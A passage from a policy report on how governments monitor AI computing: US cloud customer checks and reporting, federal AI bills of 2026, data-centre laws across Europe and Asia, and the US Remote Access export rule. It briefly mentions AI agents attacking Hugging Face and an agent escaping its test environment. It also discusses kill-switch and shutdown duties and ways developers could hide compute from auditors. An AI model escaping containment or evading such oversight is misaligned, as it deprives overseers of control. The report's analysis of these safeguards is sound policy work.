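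The other signals help to tell one kind of large job from another. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) tried to recognise particular scientific programs from power use alone on a rack of computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They achieved precision and recall of up to 95%. At that level, about one alarm in 20 is false, and the method misses about one in 20 runs of the target program. The programs were known, and their users were not trying to disguise them. The result is weaker evidence of how well the method would identify an unfamiliar AI workload on thousands of chips, and weaker still if a customer adds fake traffic to make training look like inference.

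Even error rates of 5% would also produce many false alarms in a large cloud. Suppose a provider runs 2,000 big jobs a year, of which ten are reportable training runs, and its classifier misses 5% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The classifier would catch nine or ten of the runs and raise about 100 false alarms. The provider should therefore rule out customers by size first and classify only the few jobs that remain.

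Changes in training methods are making it harder to tell training from inference. When a reasoning model attempts problems during training, the chips are running inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) therefore counts these attempts as internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents. A provider watching from outside could correctly identify a workload as inference but wrongly conclude that nobody was using it to improve a model.

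### What companies, privacy advocates and academics objected to

Cloud companies and their trade associations told the Commerce Department that providers generally can't see what customers run, and that many have promised not to look. Heim, Fist and colleagues answer that providers can work from outside signals. This works well for estimating a job's size, but less well for determining its purpose. The January 2024 proposal asked about a model's potential use in cyberattacks, which billing and power data can't reveal, so the provider would have had to ask the customer and largely believe the answer.

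The companies also feared losing foreign customers to foreign clouds. This objection applies mainly to the identity checks, which would have covered a small business in Brazil renting a single server. Very few customers rent enough computing power for a 10²⁶ run, and few foreign clouds could serve them. Egan and Heim recommend agreeing on similar checks with other countries, which would remove much of the incentive to switch, though reaching agreement would take years.

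Privacy advocates objected that the identity checks would end anonymous use of American servers, which some journalists and dissidents abroad depend on, and would create large collections of identity documents that thieves could steal. A high compute threshold again meets most of the concern, because these users need far too little computing power to reach it. Workload signals raise a separate privacy problem, because if power use alone can identify a program, a provider can learn something commercially valuable about a customer without reading any of its data. A rule that requires monitoring should therefore limit how long the provider keeps the measurements and forbid it to use them for anything else, especially since Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent machines to AI companies they also compete with.

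Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that SB 1047 would hold back academic research and open-source development. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, replied that it concerned only models costing more than $100 million to train, far beyond a university's budget. Wiener's argument was stronger on the cluster duties, because no university cluster was near 10²⁰ operations per second. Public universities' machines were probably also exempt, since the bill's definition of a "person" listed only non-governmental bodies.

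Universities had more reason to worry about the federal proposal on cloud customers. It defined IaaS to include free services on which users run their own software. A university centre that gave node-hours to a research partner in India would have had to ask a lawyer whether it was an IaaS provider and, if so, set up an identity programme for a handful of foreign accounts. Public centres already identify every user, so these programmes would have collected little new information, and the government would have lost little by exempting free academic allocations.

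Critics also doubted that the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War, could support routine reporting by AI companies in peacetime. BIS relied on its power to survey the defence industry, a power it has long used for other sectors. No court settled the question before the order was revoked. A reporting duty enacted by Congress would not have this weakness and would survive a change of president.

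### What binds today, and the bills of late 2026

American compute providers have some duties regarding their customers. Sanctions law forbids them to serve people and companies on the government's lists, however small the rental. An interim export rule addresses Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to a cloud company only if it also develops its own model.

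In September the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has nonetheless given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The deadline applies to developers, so it does not require a firm that only rents out machines to hire auditors.

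The FRONTIER Act, the furthest developed of the federal bills, also focuses on developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with two more sponsors from each party. In September it was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would register developers, receive incident reports and license independent organisations to verify what developers do. The under secretary could also raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Three sets of detailed rules would be due within 180 days.

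In the July version, any developer that passed the compute threshold would have to publish information and report incidents, regardless of revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that this closes a gap in an earlier draft, which would have let a well-funded laboratory without revenue train frontier models with no obligations. "Large" developers would also need a published safety framework, a yearly independent audit and registration. One test for this group combines $50 million in revenue with $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. About five "very large" companies would have to retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment.

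Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but the bill text had not followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The new version would extend incident reporting. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that it would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. The bill would rely on the developer's own account of its computing, checked by an outside verifier, with no separate report from the cloud provider that supplied the machines. If a developer failed to register, the government would have no second source to reveal it, whereas the old cluster reports and customer checks would have supplied one.

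Two rival proposals would intervene more directly. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, set limits on how fast capabilities grow or "on inputs to the development of frontier models", of which computing power is the most obvious. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills but note that most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

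Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would make the developer responsible for suspension, the last step of the customer check. Companies would have to keep the ability to stop their own systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to slow down or shut down after an incident. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The bill covers systems whose training cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, the same threshold as in SB 1047, and whose operator earned at least $500 million from offering them to others. It probably wouldn't have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because it applies only to incidents outside structured testing and OpenAI had not released the model involved. A shutdown duty on the compute provider, like California's, wouldn't depend on whether the model was on sale.

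One bill would bring back reports from data centres, this time on their environmental footprint. AI sites above 50 megawatts would have to file them with the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Colossus drew about 300 megawatts for its 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in early 2025. At that efficiency, 50 megawatts supports about a third of the 2023 order's speed threshold, and newer chips do more with the same power. The bill would therefore give officials a longer list of large AI sites than the order did, but no information about the sites' customers.

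### Accounting for a developer's own computing

A limit on inputs would require checking how a company uses its chips. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes the option of a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference. Dean and Larsen's proposal of 17 November is meant for less drastic shifts, in which a company moves part of its computing power from research to serving customers. They propose a set of accounts that covers every GPU-hour the company uses.

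The company logs each job's chip type and time. For research jobs, it also records the owner, the code and datasets, and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, it records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It also keeps the text of the exchange, unless it has promised the customer not to retain data. These logs contain far more than a cloud provider could see from outside, and they address the problem that much of modern training looks like inference.

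The company then converts the hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents and uses both AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Any job that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen concede that the boundary is hard to define. In their example, a company under no restraint uses 66% of its computing for capabilities research and development, including 2% that serves customers but produces results the company later trains on. With pacing, that share falls to 20%, and 51% goes to customers.

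Every two weeks, for example, the company would publish the shares, an estimate of the error, and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. Projects that used more computing power would be more likely to be selected. A third-party auditor would verify the disclosure. These disclosures would first appear in the safety framework that large developers already publish under California's SB 53, and later in financial filings or another channel with real liability for false statements.

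Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, but no company has tried the system. An error of 6% would be small enough to confirm a fall from 66% to 20%. But for OpenAI, which has 1.7 million H100-equivalents, 6% is about 100,000 chips, or 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16 bits. A company of that size could hide a cluster as fast as those covered by the 2023 order and complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run on it in a month.

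The two kinds of cheating that worry them most are using computing outside the company's books and misclassifying capabilities work. An auditor who sees only the developer's own database is unlikely to find a cluster that was never recorded there. The cloud company that rented out the machines has a contract, an invoice and a record of the hours, so a rule that let the auditor ask compute providers for the totals would make the accounts much harder to falsify.

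## Security, registration and disclosure duties on data centres outside the United States

The EU, China and Singapore already have laws that require more of data-centre operators than US federal law does, and Britain is about to follow. Most of these laws are meant to keep hospitals, banks and websites running when a data centre breaks down or is attacked. They cover a site that trains frontier models only because it is a large data centre. The exceptions are an EU duty to protect the most capable models, and Chinese and Malaysian rules on AI chips.

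Many of these laws measure a data centre's size in megawatts. Colossus drew about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other overhead. At that ratio, a one-megawatt site supports about 670 chips and would take 14 months to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A ten-megawatt site would reach it in about six weeks. Thresholds of 1 to 10 megawatts therefore cover any site suitable for frontier training, and a great many other sites.

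### The European Union

#### Cybersecurity under NIS2

The main European law for operators is NIS2, a 2022 cybersecurity directive. It covers cloud and data-centre services, generally once the company has 50 employees or exceeds €10 million in both turnover and assets. The company must register with a national authority, giving its address, contacts, internet addresses and the member states it serves. It must also manage its security risks, including those from suppliers and staff. After a significant incident, it has 24 hours to send an early warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notification and a month to send a final report. Fines for larger companies can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

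A data centre has to report a complete outage, for example, or a breach of physical access to the building. Physical breaches could matter for AI because somebody trying to steal a model's weights may try to reach the machines in person. But the registration form doesn't require information about AI chips or customers. NIS2 probably wouldn't cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face either, if it started from rented machines in Europe. The agents could attack an outside organisation without harming the cloud they ran on, so the cloud company might have no incident of its own to report.

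A developer that trains on its own machines and doesn't rent them out isn't providing a data-centre service under NIS2, though the directive may cover it for another reason. Coverage of public centres varies by country, because member states can decide whether to include universities. Sweden's law covers state agencies, according to Vinge's *Cybersäkerhetslagen hösten 2026* (2026). Linköping University, which hosts the Mimer supercomputer, is a state agency and should probably assume the law applies to it.

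Enforcement of NIS2 has barely begun. Vinge, a Swedish law firm, asked the supervisory authorities for their decisions over the summer and found that they had mostly looked at registration and incident reporting. Sweden's detailed rules on security measures have applied only since 1 October 2026. Ireland is further behind. Member states had until October 2024 to pass laws implementing NIS2, but *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* (Irish Legal News, 2026) reports that the Irish cabinet has only recently approved the publication of a bill. The delay also matters outside Ireland because NIS2 places a cloud company under the law of the country where it has its main EU establishment, and Google and Microsoft run much of their European business from Dublin.

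#### The AI Act's duty to protect the infrastructure

The AI Act does aim at frontier AI, and requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Only the developer has this duty. A developer that rents the machines can't decide who enters the building or what the host's technicians can do, so it has to obtain the necessary protection by contract. The contract would normally cover physical access, staff vetting, logs, prompt notice of a break-in, and visits by the developer's auditors.

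A commercial cloud with large AI customers will be used to such requests, but a public centre may find them harder to accept because hundreds of research groups use its machine remotely. If a later version of Apertus took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, for example, its developers would have to agree on these terms with CSCS, possibly after years of working together under ordinary academic conditions.

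#### Energy reports, gigafactories and a pending law

The EU's energy rules require more information about the site than NIS2 does. Since 2024, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment have had to report each year on their electricity and water use, waste heat and other measures. That is enough power for about 330 chips at Colossus's ratio of power to chips. The reports go into a European database, which publishes only aggregate figures. The reports don't break down electricity use by customer or give the amount used for AI.

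The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act doesn't bind anyone yet. It aims to expand computing capacity in the EU and reduce dependence on foreign cloud and AI companies, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. In September 2026 the European Parliament's research service criticised the Commission's impact assessment for gaps on data protection and the electricity grid. It also noted that the proposal had dropped a support scheme for small companies included in the Commission's preferred option. The proposal is industrial policy, so any effect on the safety of frontier models would be a by-product.

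AI gigafactories are meant for frontier models, but no safety law applies specifically to them either. The EU amended the EuroHPC regulation in January 2026 to cover them, and the chosen consortia will accept further conditions in exchange for public money. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw around 150 megawatts if it used as much power per H100-equivalent as Colossus, so it would have to file energy reports. NIS2 would also apply as soon as the site sold computing time.

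### The United Kingdom

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make data centres an "essential service", like electricity and water. The government's policy paper *Data centres*, updated in March 2026, explains why with an example from the July 2022 heatwave, when two data centres serving a hospital trust failed and most clinical computer systems at three hospitals went down. It also notes that ten operators earn 80% of the industry's revenue, so a failure at one can affect many customers.

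The bill covers data centres with a rated IT load (the power supplied to the installed computing equipment in normal operation) of at least 1 megawatt. Sites that the owner uses solely for its own computing are covered from 10 megawatts, so the bill would also cover a developer with a large private cluster, which NIS2 may not. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol, draws several megawatts and serves researchers from all over the country. The university could hardly argue that it runs the machine solely for itself, so the 1-megawatt threshold would probably apply if giving time to outside researchers counts as a data-centre service.

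Operators would have three months from their designation to give their name, address and contact details to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The government could require more information through secondary legislation, so making operators report how many AI chips they have might not need a new act. The rules would cover data centres operated by or for the Crown, but not those of the intelligence services or services that handle secret government data.

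Under the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, operators would have to report an incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) adds that they would have to identify the customers who were probably affected and keep them informed. Data-centre operators would report to Ofcom, while cloud services already answer to the Information Commissioner. A cloud company that runs its own buildings could therefore have to report the same incident to both. Microsoft has asked for an exclusion to prevent this, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

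The British duty to report is broader than the European one. Under the policy paper, it covers incidents that could have had a significant impact but didn't, with a residual category for any other incident that has a significant impact in the UK. Depending on the detailed rules, the duty might cover an AI agent that escapes from its test environment and is stopped before it does any damage.

After this year's incidents, the government added to the bill, which it had not written with AI in mind. On 12 October it said it would consider strengthening the bill against AI risks and ways to learn from near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it tabled an amendment to help officials find out how AI security incidents happen, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports. The details would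 come in secondary legislation. The government opposed a proposal by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones for a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene when an AI model malfunctions or becomes a weapon.

The bill was not yet law at the start of December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December. Even after royal assent, the data-centre duties will need secondary legislation before they take effect.

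### China

A company needs a telecommunications licence to run a commercial data centre or cloud service in China. Since November 2025, network operators have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the provincial internet regulator within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. These are general rules, with no separate category for data centres full of AI chips.

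The identifiers for computing resources come from an action plan that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published in May 2025. The plan calls for a common system of codes, so that one platform can recognise a computing resource at another centre and send work to it. The ministry wanted the standards, identifiers and rules by 2026, and standardised connections between public computing centres across the country by 2028. The main purpose is to make better use of scattered and often idle machines. Officials could also use the register to see where computing capacity is and how much is free, which no Western government can do so easily. But an action plan of this kind sets targets for ministries and provinces, and does not impose fines on operators that stay out.

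China's restriction on foreign chips specifically targets AI hardware, though its purpose is self-sufficiency. In November 2025 Reuters, citing people familiar with the matter, reported official guidance that new data centres with any state funding should use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete were to remove installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The reported guidance did not cover privately funded data centres. A state-funded centre must therefore adapt its software to Chinese chips even where the United States would have allowed the sale of an American one.

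### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places its duties on companies that develop AI or offer products or services using it, so they don't cover a data-centre operator that only rents out machines. The Act's provisions on data centres mainly direct the government to promote their construction. The safety duties for models above the compute threshold fall on the developer, so a cloud company such as Naver, which also builds its own models, has them only as a developer.

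Korean data-centre operators also have duties unrelated to frontier AI. In October 2022 a fire at a data centre in Pangyo, near Seoul, took down KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. Parliament then extended disaster-planning requirements to large data centres and strengthened the rules on protecting them and reporting interruptions.

### Malaysia

Malaysia has become one of the main places where foreign companies rent AI computing, and American officials suspect that some of its chips end up in China. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the November US rule requires export licences for five countries, including Malaysia, because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", in the rule's words. Malaysia's own measures address diversion more directly than any of the European ones.

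#### The permit of 2025

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit from its Investment, Trade and Industry Ministry to export high-performance AI chips of American origin or move them through the country. The exporter must notify the ministry at least 30 days in advance. The legal basis is the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which the government already applied to goods with military uses.

The permit applies only when chips move, so a company can import them, install them in a Malaysian data centre and rent them to a Chinese customer without needing one. This gap became visible this November in the case of Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, which reports alleged had given Chinese users access to Nvidia chips. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that if Speedmatrix had bought the GPUs for its own data centres, he couldn't see which law he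 would use to investigate, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Less than two weeks later, he said agencies were verifying the matter and referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister.

#### The plan to count chips and measure power

On 12 November 2026 Johari announced that data centres would have to disclose how many GPUs they import, as well as their electricity use, locations, operators and hyperscale customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. The government wants to monitor sites throughout their life because some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs legally and then smuggled them abroad. Johari later explained in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) that the duty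 will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls.

Comparing the two figures should expose a crude fraud, such as a company that declares 10,000 GPUs but uses almost no electricity. Smaller discrepancies are much harder to interpret. Even if an inspector could measure the power used by the chips alone, a reading of 7 megawatts would fit 10,000 Nvidia H100s at their rated 700 watts, 7,000 of the newer B200s at 1,000 watts, or 20,000 H100s at half power. The meter also includes processors, memory, networking and cooling, and months may pass between a chip's import and its first use. Tom's Hardware therefore concludes that reliable checks would need physical inventories or some way to track individual chips. The minister did not say whether operators would have to give serial numbers or admit inspectors.

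Even a perfect count of the chips would not show who is using them. If a Chinese developer rents them remotely, they stay in Malaysia and use as much power as the operator declared. Customer information would help, but on 24 November the ministry still had no details of operators' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable because operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements with them. A colocation company, which provides the building and power while its tenants bring their own machines, may not know who ultimately uses the computing. Malaysia would therefore have to extend the disclosure duty to tenants, or require them to tell the building's operator who the users are.

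The disclosure duty is still a plan, which Johari wants written into law. The Digital Ministry expects to bring a Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill to parliament in 2027 if the government approves it. In the meantime, Malaysia has promised to tell operators not to host, serve or lease space to companies on the American blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*. An operator that ignores such advice could lose its access to American chips, which may be a stronger deterrent than a Malaysian fine.

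### Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia

Singapore has gone further in regulating the data centre itself. Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026, creating two licences. The first, for security and continuity, applies to data centres that need at least 10 megawatts for their computing equipment and to cloud services that have averaged at least S$100 million a year in revenue from users in Singapore over three years. CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability* reports that this revenue must come from infrastructure as a service or from platforms on which customers build software. The second licence covers energy efficiency and starts at 3 megawatts, enough for about 2,000 chips at Colossus's ratio of power to chips.

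Holders of the security licence will have to report certain cyber incidents and disruptions to the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which will pass information to the national cybersecurity agency. About two-thirds of Singapore's 70 data centres exceed the thresholds for this licence, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026). Most breaches carry a maximum penalty of S$1 million or 10% of annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. Operators must apply for their licences by mid-2027, but the detailed requirements will follow only from 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Data centre operators seek adequate time to meet green targets*. The requirements will build on advisory guidelines from 2025, which already recommend that cloud services control privileged accounts and keep audit logs.

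None of this requires an operator to declare its AI chips or check what a customer is training. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November that it was not Singapore's role to enforce other countries' export controls, but he offered to help with American inspections, according to The Standard's *Singapore invites US to inspect use of advanced AI chips* (2026). HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that he also said Singapore's authorities knew exactly how data centres there used their advanced chips.

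Even if Wong's assurance is true, it may not address most of the problem. According to HeadTopics, Singapore accounts for 22% of Nvidia's global chip revenue, but only 1% of the chips are used there. Most of the rest go straight to other countries, where a Singapore licence has no effect. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said on 27 November that the government was reviewing how to strengthen its rules and monitoring, but had not decided on any measures. He also said Singapore lacked information about activities abroad and needed evidence from other governments, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts* (2026).

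Thailand froze approvals for new data-centre projects in 2026 while it develops national standards, mainly because of pressure on electricity, water and land. The freeze limits the number of sites but does not require existing ones to disclose information about their chips. Indonesia has required private operators of online services, including cloud companies, to register with its communications ministry under rules from 2020. The registration was designed for online services in general, and the ministry learns little from it about computing power.

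### The duties by country

| Country | Who is bound | What must be reported | To whom | Legal status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (NIS2) | medium-sized and large cloud and data-centre services | registration details; significant incidents within 24 and 72 hours | national authorities | in force, but some national laws are late |
| EU (AI Act) | developers of systemic-risk models; hosts only through contracts | serious incidents, by the developer | European Commission's AI Office | in force |
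| EU (energy rules) | data centres from 500 kilowatts | yearly figures on electricity, water and waste heat | European database | in force |
| United Kingdom | data centres from 1 megawatt; from 10 if solely for the owner's use | contact details; incidents within 24 and 72 hours | Ofcom | bill in its final parliamentary stages |
| China | network operators, including data centres | serious incidents within four hours, or one for critical infrastructure | internet regulator or the authority for the sector | in force |
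| China (identifiers) | mainly public computing centres | computing resources under common codes | platforms under the ministry's plan | action plan of 2025 |
| South Korea | large data centres | interruptions of service | science ministry | in force, separate from the AI Basic Act |
| Malaysia (permit) | anyone exporting or moving US-origin AI chips through the country | planned shipments, 30 days ahead | trade ministry | in force since July 2025 |
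| Malaysia (disclosure) | data-centre operators | controlled GPUs, power use, locations, operators and large customers | government; the details are open | planned |
| Singapore | data centres from 10 megawatts and large cloud services | cyber incidents and disruptions | IMDA | passed in October 2026; licences due by mid-2027 |
| Thailand | developers of new data-centre projects | no chip disclosure | none | approvals frozen while standards are developed |
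| Indonesia | private online services, including clouds | registration details | communications ministry | in force |

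## When renting out computing power needs a US export licence

Since November 2026, the US Remote Access Rule has required an export licence to rent American AI chips in data centres outside the United States to Chinese companies, above a fairly low limit. US law did not appear to prevent such rentals before then, and Malaysian and Singaporean law still does not. Chip sellers must find out who will use the chips, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

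### From the 2009 opinion to the Remote Access Rule

Export controls traditionally apply to goods, software and technology that cross a border. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that selling computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS took a similar view of software that foreigners could use on an American server but not download.

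These opinions mattered much more once BIS began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of the most advanced American chips (National Law Review, 2026). Smugglers probably took some of those chips to China, but a Chinese company had less need for smuggling if it could rent the same chips in Malaysia, apparently legally.

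In October 2023 BIS added a headquarters test, which required a licence to ship advanced chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5. A Beijing company could no longer have H100s delivered to its Singapore subsidiary without a licence. The rule left open whether chips were also "for" the Beijing company if an independent Singapore firm bought them, kept them and rented them to that company, and BIS and the export lawyers now disagree about this.

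The Biden administration's last attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS published as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the country and the buyer. It also added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights. This control affected cloud services because a Chinese customer that trained such a model on rented chips might have needed a licence to take its weights to China.

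In May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. In guidance issued the same month, the administration told exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, and warned them that they might need a licence if they knew a foreign cloud would train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes. Ordinary commercial rentals still seemed to be lawful.

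BIS narrowed the non-enforcement policy in June 2026. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the headquarters test predates the Diffusion Rule, so exporters still had to apply for the licences that test requires. But BIS said that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the regulations did not have to stop using the chips they already had.

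The Remote Access Rule followed in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). WilmerHale sees the wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

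The rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. It keeps the worldwide scope of an older provision that can bring foreign-made chips under American law if they depend on American technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That scope matters because a chip can travel from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia without entering the United States.

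### Which services need a licence

The control on data centres is in § 744.24, a new section of the EAR. Suppose a company in Norway orders 5,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a start-up in Beijing.

Covered items include the H100 and the other advanced AI chips in category 3A090 of the American control list, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. This section does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately. A server built in Europe around Nvidia chips can be covered. The Export Administration Regulations normally exempt foreign products with only a small share of controlled American content, but the new rule removes that exemption when the company passing on the server knows it will be put to a restricted use.

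Section 744.24 applies to data centres in any foreign country, including those on good terms with the United States, such as Norway. It would apply even if Amazon or Microsoft ran the Norwegian site because, as WilmerHale points out, it has no exception for data centres run by American companies. American-owned recipients can be exempt from a separate licence requirement in the rule, which covers shipments to five countries with a high risk of diversion.

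#### The customer

The Beijing start-up is a restricted customer because its headquarters are in a Country Group D:5 country. The group has 22 members, and BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China. A subsidiary elsewhere is also restricted if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country. Volvo Cars, for example, is Swedish, but its majority owner, Geely, is based in Hangzhou, China. If Geely counts as its ultimate parent, a data centre in Sweden might need a licence to let Volvo train driver-assistance software on a thousand H100s.

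The test applies to organisations rather than people, so a Norwegian company does not become a restricted customer by employing a Chinese engineer.

#### The limit

The licence requirement starts when restricted customers have access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the operation. For the H100 at 16 bits:

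989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast, so the result is the same. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips concerned. The start-up's 1,000 chips come to 15.8 million, so the Norwegian company's supplier needs a licence. The other 4,000 don't count unless a restricted customer can use them too.

The supplier can't avoid the limit by dividing the order between two sites if those sites are "linked data centres". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes these as facilities connected by physical or digital networks so that they can operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Large clouds are built this way, so a customer with 400 H100s in Oslo and 400 in Frankfurt may well be over the limit. Morrison Foerster suggests operators consider keeping the computing for restricted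 customers separate from the rest.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also notes that the rule is unclear on whether an operator must count the access of unrelated restricted customers together. Three Chinese companies with access to 300 H100s each would together exceed the limit, though none would exceed it alone. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator will count them together.

#### The customer's customer

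The rule also covers indirect access, such as the start-up asking a Singapore company to rent the chips in its place. According to the rule's preamble, a licence may be needed when the supplier knows that the data centre's customer is training models for a restricted company, taking part in that training, or providing models to one.

The last of these is broad. If a French developer rents 1,000 H100s and sells a chatbot to businesses in many countries, it could bring the data centre it rents from within the rule by taking on a Chinese company as a customer. It would make sense to count only the computing that serves the Chinese company, but the data centre's operator would need the developer's records to do that, and an ordinary contract for computing time wouldn't give it access to them.

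#### A later change of use

A licence may become necessary years after the chips arrive. Under the rule, switching the chips from a permitted use to a restricted one counts as a "transfer (in-country)", which the law treats much like an export. If the Norwegian company serves only European customers at first and takes on the Beijing start-up in 2028, the company itself has to get the licence, even if it had no part in the original export.

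National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers shipping without a licence must warn the recipient about this and tell it to follow BIS's guidance on checking customers. BIS can also write to an individual company to require a licence for particular items if it sees an unacceptable risk.

#### Recommendation systems

The rule makes an exception for a "commercial recommender system". If restricted customers use the data centre for nothing else, the exporter needs no licence, provided it tells BIS about the deal. A recommender system ranks, filters or suggests products or content, such as the next video in a social media feed. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the exception is justified because these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

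Both the design and the use must be exclusively for recommendations, and a system that generates new content doesn't qualify. A Chinese shopping site could therefore rank its products on 2,000 rented H100s without a licence, but it would lose the exception if it also used them to write product descriptions. A customer can switch the chips from one job to the other in minutes. An operator that relies on the exception needs some way to detect the switch, and power use or network traffic would probably not be enough to tell a large recommender from a language model.

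A supplier whose deal falls outside this exception has to apply for a licence, and BIS reviews applications case by case. None of the general licence exceptions in the EAR is available.

### An unanswered question counts as knowledge

A licence is needed only if the exporter, or whoever passes on the chips, has "knowledge" of the restricted use at the time of the transaction, which under the EAR includes being aware that such use is highly probable. A supplier might therefore be tempted to ask as little as possible about the use.

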